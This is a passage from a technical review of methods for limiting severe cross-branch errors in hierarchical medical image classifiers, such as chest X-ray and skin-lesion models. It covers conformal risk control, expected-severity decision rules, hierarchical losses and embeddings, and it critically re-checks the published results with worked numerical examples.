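### When the assumptions fail

The method needs a loss that never rises as the setting gets more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The CAE rate lacks this property when it leaves out images with no reported labels. Their fix for such losses is to count a case as an error at a given threshold if it would be an error there or at any lower threshold. An image with no reported labels then counts as an error if the first label the model would report as the threshold falls is from a wrong branch. This seems a reasonable way to treat these images, since it separates those where the first label would be right from those where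 it would be badly wrong.

Later work covers losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. For an arbitrary loss and a fixed grid of thresholds, the limit holds up to an extra margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds a margin of the same order, $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$ for a grid of $m$ thresholds.

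These margins are too large for a 1% limit. With 101 thresholds and 500 cases, the bound by Angelopoulos adds about 10.5 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about 67,000 cases. His bound is much tighter for the error rate among only the cases a model answers. If removing one calibration case moves the chosen threshold by an average of two places in the confidence ranking, the margin for 500 cases and a 1% limit is about 0.8 points. That still nearly doubles the limit, so counting unanswered cases as errors allows a much smaller margin if the team can accept it.

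The method also requires at least one safe setting. Reporting every label is safe for abnormal studies, but it makes every normal study a CAE if "no finding" is its own branch. In that case, the team should calibrate only on abnormal studies and set a separate limit on false alarms.

Finally, the calibration cases have to resemble the patients the model will see. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the effect of a mismatch by summing the statistical distances between each calibration case and the new patient. With 500 cases, a distance of only 0.001 per case adds 0.5 to the limit, so the bound is of little use at a different hospital. If only the mix of images differs, and the team knows how it differs, the team can weight the calibration cases to match. Otherwise, it needs a few hundred labelled cases from the new hospital.

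### Picking the label with the lowest expected severity

If each image has one label, there is no threshold to set, and the usual rule is to pick the most probable label. Karthik and colleagues replace this with conditional risk minimisation, which picks the label with the lowest expected severity. If $p_j$ is the probability of label $j$ and $C_{kj}$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor of $k$ and $j$, the rule is

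$$\hat y = \arg\min_k \sum_j C_{kj}\,p_j$$

Suppose a model gives fracture a probability of 0.40, nodule 0.35 and hyperinflated lung 0.25. In the example tree, the severities are:

| Answer | If the truth is fracture (0.40) | If it is nodule (0.35) | If it is hyperinflated lung (0.25) | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Nodule | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Hyperinflated lung | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.55 |

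The rule picks nodule, although fracture is more likely, because the lung labels have a total probability of 60%. The chance of an exactly correct answer falls from 40% to 35%, but the chance of a cross-branch error falls from 60% to 40%.

The method is most useful when the model is unsure. Karthik and colleagues prove that, for any tree, the rule always picks the top label if its probability is above 0.5. Suppose the top label is $i$, the alternative is $j$, and their lowest common ancestor has height $h$. If the true label is not below that ancestor, the two answers are equally severe mistakes, so only the labels below it affect the choice. Those labels add at least $h\,p_i$ to the expected severity of answering $j$, because the true label is $i$ with probability $p_i$ and answering $j$ then has severity $h$. They add at most $h(1-p_i)$ to the expected severity of answering $i$, because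 no mistake among them has severity greater than $h$. If $p_i$ is above 0.5, the second amount is smaller, so the rule picks $i$.

Conditional risk minimisation cannot correct a confident mistake. In the X-ray that Schaper and colleagues use to illustrate a CAE, the model scored the wrong label, nodule, at 0.62. If that score were a probability, the rule would leave the error in place. Karthik and colleagues found that modern networks give their top label a probability above 0.5 on a significant number of test images, and that most of the rule's benefit was in how it ordered the lower-ranked labels.

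Overconfidence makes this worse. If the network's raw scores were three times too large, the probabilities in the example would be 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, and the rule would keep fracture. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on validation data. A team should do this before applying the rule, which minimises expected severity only if the probabilities are right. The rule also needs probabilities that sum to 1 over the labels. Multi-label scores don't sum to 1, which may be part of the reason the rule went wrong on CheXpert.

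The theorem applies to tree heights but not to clinical costs. In the illustrative cost matrix for skin lesions, calling a melanoma a nevus has a cost of 10 and calling a nevus a melanoma has a cost of 1. If the model gives nevus a probability of 0.85 and melanoma 0.15, the expected cost is 1.5 for answering "nevus" and 0.85 for answering "melanoma". The rule picks melanoma whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. With tree heights, the rule would never overrule a label with a probability of 0.85, so in medicine the choice of costs probably matters more than the decision to use this rule.

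### Answering with a parent label

When a model's confidence is split between labels, it can predict their common parent instead. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a brain scan for which a model assigns a confidence of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. A system that must either name the type or abstain would abstain, while one that can use the label tree would report a malignant tumour with 99% confidence.

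Their main method, Climbing, starts at the most probable leaf and moves up the tree until it reaches a node whose probability is above a threshold. A node's probability is the sum of the temperature-scaled probabilities of the leaves below it. For each calibration example, they find the lowest threshold that makes the answer correct, where an ancestor of the true label also counts as correct. They then sort these thresholds and choose the one that gives the target accuracy, with nearly the same finite-sample correction as conformal risk control.

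They tested this on 1,115 image classifiers for everyday photographs, with 5,000 calibration images each time. For targets of 90% or more, accuracy was within 0.02 percentage points of the target on average. They scored the detail of each answer from 0 for the root to 1 for a leaf. The score averaged 0.76 at a target of 95%, 0.40 at 99% and 0.26 at 99.5%. High accuracy therefore came mostly from vague answers, and even "root" counts as correct.

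Climbing does much less for severe errors than for near misses. If the model's most probable leaf for a fracture is osteopenia, moving up one step gives "skeletal abnormalities", which is true. If the most probable leaf is nodule, every node above it except the root is wrong. Climbing can prevent cross-branch errors like this one only by answering with the root, which is the same as giving no answer.

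With a threshold of 0.5, two methods give different answers for the example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Climbing starts at fracture, finds 0.40 at each node below the root, and ends at the root. Another method that Goren and colleagues tested picks the most specific node anywhere in the tree whose probability is above the threshold, which here is "pulmonary patterns", at 0.60. On average over the photograph classifiers, Climbing improved the trade-off between errors and detail by 14.9% compared with plain refusal, while the other method improved it by 6.9%. But those averages don't count cross-branch errors separately.

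When a classifier is unsure which branch is right, a short list may be a better answer than a single node. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, combine up to a fixed number of nodes into an answer that contains the truth at a guaranteed rate. For their example photograph of a wildflower, the one-node answer was the root, which covers all 1,000 species. With up to three nodes, the answer was three similar-looking species, including the right one. For the uncertain X-ray, the two nodes "fracture" and "pulmonary patterns" cover all the probability. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) also mixes specific labels with their ancestors while keeping the guarantee, and it allows labels with several parents, as in SNOMED CT.

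### What a vague answer is worth in a clinic

The largest recent medical test of this idea is on surgical video. In *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model name each instrument on screen, its action and the tissue it was acting on. A system that reported only complete descriptions it was confident about kept 1,348 of 8,010 detected instruments and dropped 6,662. When the system could leave out the tissue, or both the tissue and the action, it gave correct partial descriptions for 5,329 (80.0%) of the dropped instruments, correct complete descriptions for 405 and wrong descriptions for 928.

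The 80% includes 1,601 reports that name only the instrument, which a surgeon watching the video can already see. The system also withheld more correct details (4,444) than wrong ones (3,078). Xue and colleagues gave one third of full credit for each correct level of detail, and suggest that future work base these weights on a specific task.

Their results also show that an error limit can fail on new data. They set the thresholds for a 10% error rate, weighted by the amount of detail in each report. Three versions of the method had error rates between 7.9% and 9.7% on eight test videos, but between 16.4% and 17.8% on three further videos, with the method and thresholds unchanged. They did not use a conformal correction, but it would not have guaranteed the limit for a different kind of video.

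Whether a vague diagnosis helps depends on what the doctor does next. The dermatology rubric in *SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a parent label as correct if the treatment would be the same or differ only by the lesion's location. It also accepts a less specific label that a doctor can still act on. Labels too broad to guide a decision, such as "dermatitis" and "skin cancer", count as wrong. It is also wrong to confuse sibling diseases or to mistake a benign disease for a malignant one, or the reverse.

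This can be true even though "malignant" was the valuable part of the answer in the brain tumour example. A dermatologist can't choose an operation from the label "skin cancer", but a family doctor could use it to decide to send the patient to a dermatologist. The rubric also has a practical weakness because the paper reports only how often answers were correct. A correct parent label scores the same as an exact diagnosis, and a benign label for a cancer scores the same as a harmless mix-up between sibling labels, so a reader can't tell how many answers of each kind there were.

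Sometimes the available information isn't enough to identify the exact disease. *DermKG* (2026) describes skin lesions with 48 visual concepts, such as "erythema" (redness). Even when dermatologists supplied the concepts, the best possible accuracy for the exact disease was 38.9%, because many diseases share a description. The best possible accuracy for broad categories is much higher. But the system's seven most common confusions were all lesions from rarer categories that it classified as inflammatory. Because the category itself was wrong, a less specific answer would not have corrected these errors.

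One way to decide when a model should give a vague answer is to add that answer to the cost matrix, with a value based on what happens to the patient next. Suppose the matrix assigns 10 to a missed melanoma, 1 to an unnecessary excision, and 0.3 to the specialist visit that follows the answer "melanocytic lesion". The model should then answer "nevus" if the probability of melanoma is below 3%, "melanoma" if it is above 70%, and "melanocytic lesion" in between. If the nearest specialist is far away and the visit is assigned 0.8, the vague answer is best only between 8% and 20%.

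## Training a model so that its mistakes stay in the right branch

A decision rule has to work with the scores a model produces, but training can change those scores. If a model mistakes a fracture for a nodule, a lower threshold can add the right label next to the wrong one, but it cannot make the model better at detecting fractures. Researchers have built the label tree into training by weighting the loss by level, arranging the labels in the model's embedding space from general to specific, and giving the model a separate decision at each fork.

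### A loss split by level

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. It ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Bertinetto and colleagues' hierarchical cross-entropy splits this penalty along the path from the true label $C^{(0)}$ up to the root $C^{(h)}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=0}^{h-1} \lambda(C^{(l)})\,\log p(C^{(l)} \mid C^{(l+1)}), \qquad \lambda(C) = e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}(C)}$$

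Each term measures how much of a parent's probability went to the correct child. With all the weights at 1, the sum is ordinary cross-entropy. As $\alpha$ grows, decisions far from the root count for less.

Suppose two models each give a probability of 0.4 to the correct label, fracture. The first puts the other 0.6 on osteopenia and the second puts it on nodule. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92 for both. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the example tree, the hierarchical loss is 0.20 for the first model and 0.56 for the second, because the second put 0.6 of its probability in the wrong branch at the first fork.

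A light weighting can make mistakes slightly less severe without reducing accuracy. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, Bertinetto and colleagues found a 44.0% error rate with both ordinary cross-entropy and the hierarchical version at $\alpha = 0.1$, but the hierarchical version lowered the mean height per mistake from 2.43 to 2.33. On their ImageNet subset, however, the lightest setting they tested raised the error rate from 31.6% to 32.3% and slightly worsened the mean height over all cases. Karthik and colleagues later found that networks trained with a strong setting gave unreliable probabilities, which is a problem for any threshold or expected-cost rule applied afterwards.

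The tree also has to place classes that look alike in the images near each other. Bertinetto and colleagues repeated their experiments with the tree's nodes shuffled at random, and the networks became far worse at keeping mistakes close to the truth in the shuffled tree. Training a network on ICD-10 chapters, which separate lookalikes such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, may therefore help little.

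In dermatology, a poorly chosen label tree could do harm. A tree organized by cell type separates melanoma from nevus at its lower level. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that decision gets only 61% of the weight of the decision above it, so training puts less emphasis on the distinction that matters most to the patient.

The formula also needs exactly one true label per image. When Srivastava and Mishra converted CheXpert to that form, the number of false positives at least doubled. *All Mistakes Are Not Equal* (2022) proposes a version for images with several true labels. It assigns each wrong label to the "sphere of influence" of one true label and grades it by the distance between the two. *Taxlifier* (2026) builds a tree of lung conditions into either the loss or the model's raw scores for chest X-rays. It reports better classification, which does not necessarily mean milder mistakes.

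### Embeddings ordered from general to specific

A vision-language model represents each description as a point, called an embedding. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, noticed that such models tend to put general words in more central positions than specific ones. They use the embedding of an empty caption as the root $r$, since an empty caption fits any image, and measure the angle by which a specific description $e'$ deviates from the line that runs outward from the root through a general one, $e$:

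$$\Xi_r(e,e') = \arccos\big(\text{sim}(e-r,\; e'-e)\big)$$

Here sim is cosine similarity. Training then minimises the difference between the angle to a correct description and the angle to a wrong one, $e''$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RE} = \Xi_r(e,e') - \Xi_r(e,e'')$$

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the root is at (0, 0) and "pulmonary and pleural diseases" is at (1, 0). Each description's angle is measured at (1, 0), from the line that runs from the root through that point and beyond. The correct description, "pulmonary patterns", is at (2, 0.5) and has an angle of 27°. The incorrect one, "thoracic structural abnormalities", is at (0, 1) and has an angle of 135°. The loss is the first angle minus the second, or −108°, and it falls further as the correct description moves closer to the line.

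The correct and wrong descriptions come from pairs of chains. For a photograph of a goat, the positive chain starts with "animal" and "goat" and ends with a full caption, while the negative chain starts with "portrait" and "frog". Alper and Averbuch-Elor built chains for 73,000 images and retrained only the part of the model that processes text. In a base-sized CLIP, the share of correct descriptions that the model retrieved rose from 36% to 47%, and its scores on standard image tests barely changed.

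Schaper and colleagues adapted this to the PadChest-GR taxonomy. One of their positive chains runs from "pulmonary and pleural diseases" through "pulmonary patterns" and "hyperinflated lung" to "signs of air trapping". They make the negative chain by replacing each label with a sibling that they treat as mutually exclusive. For example, "thoracic structural abnormalities" replaces "pulmonary and pleural diseases".

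No lung disease is a skeletal abnormality, but one X-ray can need both labels, because a patient can have hyperinflated lungs and a broken rib. Alper and Averbuch-Elor list a related limitation of their method, which gives each image one chain of descriptions although the possible descriptions branch. This limitation matters more for chest X-rays, where an abnormal study has more than two findings on average.

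### What fine-tuning did to CLIP

Schaper and colleagues started with CLIP, the general model, and tried two kinds of fine-tuning separately and together. The ordinary kind, which they call SigLIP fine-tuning, trains the model's last layers to match X-rays to sentences from their reports, without using the tree. The other kind uses the radial embedding loss. All figures are percentages.

| Fine-tuning | Threshold | Macro F1 | Distance score | Overlap score | CAE rate |
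|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best F1 | 11.51 | 3.43 | 33.27 | 0.5 |
| Radial only | Best F1 | 10.80 | 1.19 | 30.73 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary only | Best F1 | 24.38 | 19.60 | 39.02 | 35.6 |
| Both | Best F1 | 21.79 | 17.99 | 37.30 | 6.4 |
| None | CAE limit | 10.14 | 2.32 | 34.56 | 1.5 |
| Radial only | CAE limit | 10.87 | 1.37 | 31.06 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary only | CAE limit | 17.33 | 5.71 | 30.26 | 3.5 |
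| Both | CAE limit | 21.17 | 15.01 | 33.69 | 1.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubles F1, but it also raises the CAE rate from 0.5% to 35.6%. The increase probably comes from the model predicting fewer labels, rather than from it learning to confuse bones with lungs. The untrained model's rate was probably low because it predicted long lists of labels. The fine-tuned model's lists are shorter, so its wrong answers show up as CAEs.

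Adding radial embeddings cuts the CAE rate to 6.4% and lowers F1 by 2.6 points. The overlap score also falls, from 39.0 to 37.3, although 29 in every 100 studies stop being CAEs. If wrong labels had moved into the right branch, the overlap score should have risen, because a CAE earns no overlap below the root and a near miss earns some. Longer lists of labels would explain both the lower CAE rate and the lower overlap score, since the extra labels would put some cases in the right branch and add wrong labels to others. The paper does not publish the number of labels per image, which would show whether the lists got longer.

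The rows with the CAE limit are better evidence for radial embeddings. There the model with both kinds of fine-tuning has a higher F1 than the one with ordinary fine-tuning (21.17 against 17.33) and a lower CAE rate (1.6% against 3.5%), so it did not raise F1 by making more catastrophic errors. The gap in F1 is larger than test-set noise, since the 95% interval for the combined model is 19.74 to 22.51, but that interval does not cover variation between training runs.

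The combined model also beats MedSigLIP, the strongest zero-shot model, which has an F1 of 17.93 and a CAE rate of 0.9% under the same limit. But only the combined model was trained on PadChest-GR. Applying the same fine-tuning to MedSigLIP would be a fairer test of whether a medical model still needs the tree.

### Does agreement with the taxonomy lower the CAE rate?

Schaper and colleagues explain their result by the geometry of the embeddings. They measure it with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of labels along a path with their distances from the root. A path of four labels has six pairs. If the model puts five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. They write that better alignment "translates into lower CAE rates". The six models' figures are:

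| Model | Kendall's tau | CAE rate, best F1 | CAE rate, CAE limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with both kinds of fine-tuning | 0.86 | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| PubMedCLIP | 0.72 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| MedCLIP | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| MedSigLIP | −0.17 | 19.5% | 0.9% |
| BiomedCLIP | −0.69 | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The two models with a negative tau have the highest CAE rates at the best-F1 thresholds. Among the other four, the rate rises with each increase in tau, from 0.2% for MedCLIP to 6.4% for the fine-tuned model, which is the opposite of the claimed order. The rank correlation over all six models is −0.37, or 0.03 with the CAE limit. With six models, it would have to reach about ±0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these data do not support the claim.

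The only comparison that uses the same starting model does not support it either. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's tau from 0.25 to 0.86, but its CAE rate also rose, from 0.5% to 6.4% at the best-F1 threshold and from 1.5% to 1.6% under the limit.

Tau would be a poor predictor even with more models, because it is computed on one path at a time. A model could order "skeletal abnormalities" before "fracture" and "pulmonary patterns" before "nodule", score a perfect 1 on both paths, and still match every fracture image to "nodule". Tau also stays the same when the threshold moves, while the CAE rate can change a lot. A more direct measure, which uses the images and needs no threshold, is the share of abnormal images whose highest-scoring label is in a branch with a true finding.

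### One decision at each fork

Liu and Zhuang build the tree into the classifier. Their model, H²EDL (August 2026), has a small output layer at every node with two or more children, which produces an amount of evidence for each child. In the standard setup, the model adds 1 to each amount and divides by the new total to get probabilities.

Suppose that, for an X-ray of a fracture, the root layer outputs 8 units of evidence for the skeletal branch and none for the lungs. The probabilities are then 9/10 and 1/10. If the evidence within the skeletal branch is 1 unit for fracture and none for osteopenia, their probabilities within that branch are 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying along each path gives 0.6 for fracture, 0.3 for osteopenia and 0.1 for everything in the lungs.

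The model also outputs an uncertainty score for each decision, calculated as the number of children divided by the total. The score is higher when there is less evidence. In this example, it is 0.2 at the root and 0.67 at the second fork, so the prediction of the branch is fairly certain but the prediction of the finding is not.

During training, each image teaches only the decisions on its own path. The root decision learns from every image, and an image with only a coarse label can still teach the upper forks. Liu and Zhuang tested this by replacing three quarters of the exact labels in DERM12345, the skin collection, with top-level ones. Balanced accuracy at the top level, which weights every class equally, fell by 0.4 points for H²EDL and by 3.8 for an ordinary flat model that discarded those images. (The flat model did at least as well on exact labels, at 52.0% against 51.2%.)

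A model that makes a decision at each fork can still give a final answer outside the most probable branch. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the final label would still be fracture. On FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of aircraft photographs labelled by manufacturer, family and variant, the plain model's answers at all three levels agreed with its final label for 93% of the photographs.

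#### Results on aircraft and skin

Liu and Zhuang compared H²EDL with a flat network on the same backbone, over three training runs each. The two were statistically tied in exact-label accuracy on both collections. On aircraft, 46.2% of H²EDL's errors were still within the right manufacturer, against 38.9% for the flat network.

On the skin data, 30.0% of H²EDL's errors kept the right class at the second level of the tree. Liu and Zhuang report that this is better than the flat network, but by less than on aircraft. All four versions of H²EDL also had higher balanced accuracy than the flat network at the two middle levels, with 58.7–59.7% against 55.5% at one and 48.1–48.8% against 45.1% at the other. At the top level they scored 86.7–88.6% against 86.8%, a difference within the noise between runs. The skin test therefore shows a gain in the middle of the tree but does not show fewer cross-branch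 errors.

When the correct answer to a single four-way decision, the super-class decision, was supplied, accuracy on the exact skin label rose from about 57% to 79%. Most of the errors come from this coarse decision, and none of the methods improves it much. At any given depth, the methods differed by at most 1.3 points.

It is less clear which choice that is. Supplying the right answer helps only on images where the model chose wrongly, so the model must have got that decision wrong on at least 22% of images. Yet balanced accuracy at the top level is about 87%, which means an average error of only about 13% per class. The common classes may be harder than the rare ones, or the decisive choice may be one level lower. The second explanation fits the severity figures, since 70% of H²EDL's errors lose the right second-level class and Liu and Zhuang attribute 70–74% of errors to the four-way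 choice. A team would need to identify the decisive choice before acting on this finding, for example by collecting more images near the boundary.

Liu and Zhuang compare the severity of their model's mistakes only with that of the flat network. They also trained a version with an ordinary probability at each fork and no evidence, but they do not report how severe its mistakes were. The gain on aircraft could therefore come from the tree alone.

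### Learning the coarse classes first

Du, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, train a network in stages that follow the label tree. They first train the early layers to make a two-way choice, then add layers, split the classes further and continue training until the whole network handles the full list. They call this nested semantic cascade learning.

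Their severity measure checks the prediction at each of $L$ levels, counts 1 for each wrong level and 0 for each right one, and divides the sum by $L$. A final label in the wrong top-level group would score 1, and one that is wrong only at the last of four levels would score 0.25. These are the results for the cascade and for the same kind of network trained in one go:

| Dataset | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: severity | Flat network: accuracy | Flat network: severity |
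|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 84.4% | 0.10 | 83.1% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.2% | 0.29 | 53.9% | 0.88 |
| CheXpert (6 classes) | 59.8% | 0.40 | 56.9% | 0.70 |

The flat network's severity figures cannot describe its final labels. A correct label scores 0 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average severity cannot exceed the error rate. But on CIFAR-10 the flat network has a severity of 0.76 and an error rate of 17%. The apparent large reductions in severity at similar accuracy, at least on the first and last datasets, may therefore be misleading.

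With four levels, that requires the flat network to be wrong about 96% of the time at the three coarser ones, one of which has only two classes. Guessing would do much better. Most likely, Du and colleagues scored the flat network's early layers on coarse questions that those layers never learned to answer. A fair comparison would take each network's final label and look up its coarse group.

Another problem is that the CheXpert test set contains only 91 images, so the difference in accuracy amounts to two or three X-rays. Du and colleagues derived the groups by clustering the names of the conditions, which failed to separate "no finding" from the diseases. Severity was also low with a tree based on medical knowledge.

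Two of the paper's checks are still worth copying. A cascade trained on random groups of the same sizes reached similar accuracy, but its mistakes were more severe. Hierarchical cross-entropy in ordinary training reduced severity only negligibly.

### Penalising the worst confusions directly

The training loss can also weight mistakes by their harm instead of by tree distance. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) sorts classes into benign and malignant and multiplies the cross-entropy for each image by a penalty that depends on the model's current prediction. The penalty is 1 for a confusion within a group, 5 for calling a benign lesion malignant and 20 for calling a malignant one benign. Unlike tree distance, this penalty depends on the direction of the mistake.

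On a set of skin images, they compared this with focal loss, a common method that gives more weight to difficult images. They counted precancerous actinic keratosis as malignant.

| Kind of error | Focal loss | Risk-calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant called benign | 121 | 56 |
| Benign called malignant | 176 | 252 |
| Wrong label in the right group | 113 | 109 |
| All errors | 410 | 417 |

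By these counts, the new loss prevents 65 missed cancers but adds 76 false alarms, and the total number of errors hardly changes. But the paper also reports that accuracy fell from 80.9% to 76.1%. Seven extra errors would lower accuracy by 4.8 points only on a test set of about 146 images, so the counts and the accuracies cannot come from the same test.

The headline result is a 92.4% cut in missed cancers on prostate tissue, but accuracy also fell from 71.1% to 57.8%. The result from a different network on the same tissue is more convincing, because missed cancers fell from 9.1% to 6.2% while accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.3%.

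Another result in the paper comes close to a matched comparison, though Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates dismiss it as marginal. With a penalty of 10 in both directions, the model missed 32.6% of malignant skin lesions, compared with 39.1% for ordinary cross-entropy, or about 20 fewer of the 307. Macro F1 was nearly the same (0.650 and 0.649). Their table does not include a false-alarm count for this setting.

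None of the methods they compared against adjusts the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold for "malignant" in the focal-loss model would also have reduced missed cancers and increased false alarms, with no retraining. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), by the same two researchers, keeps the first classifier unchanged and trains a second one to catch its severe mistakes, which adds computation for every image.

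### Telling fewer severe errors from extra minor ones

A falling average severity is not enough, because a model can lower it by adding near misses. The useful figures are counts per 100 test cases. For H²EDL on aircraft they follow approximately from the published accuracies and shares, because the variants are about equally common:

| Per 100 photographs | Flat network | H²EDL |
|---|---|---|
| Right variant | 53.6 | 54.9 |
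| Wrong variant, right manufacturer | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| Wrong manufacturer | 28.4 | 24.3 |

H²EDL makes about four fewer severe errors and three more minor ones, and slightly more of its answers are right, so this is a real improvement. The share of errors with the right manufacturer would also have gone up if the last row had stayed at 28.4 while the middle one rose, but without any benefit.

The retrained model should also have to outperform the old model with a better decision rule. When Liu and Zhuang chose the manufacturer by summing the probabilities of its variants, balanced accuracy was 78.0% for H²EDL and 77.1% for the flat network. These figures weight the photographs differently from those in the table, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the flat network's most likely variant often came from the wrong manufacturer even though the right one had the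 highest total probability. Choosing the manufacturer first might recover much of the gain without retraining.

In multi-label data, comparing two models with the same total number of errors is not enough, because a model can avoid CAEs by reporting more labels. A team can vary the threshold for both models and plot the CAE rate against the average number of labels reported per image. Training has helped if, at the same number of labels, the new model has a lower CAE rate and its F1 is no worse.

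Finally, because severe errors are rare, the team should test both models on the same images and compare them case by case. Suppose that, among 1,000 X-rays, the old model alone makes a cross-branch error on 30 and the new model alone on 15. If the models were equally likely to make these errors, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 12 and 6, it would occur about 24% of the time, so a similar drop on a small test set may be luck. Retraining from a few different random starting points shows how much of the difference comes from chance in training.
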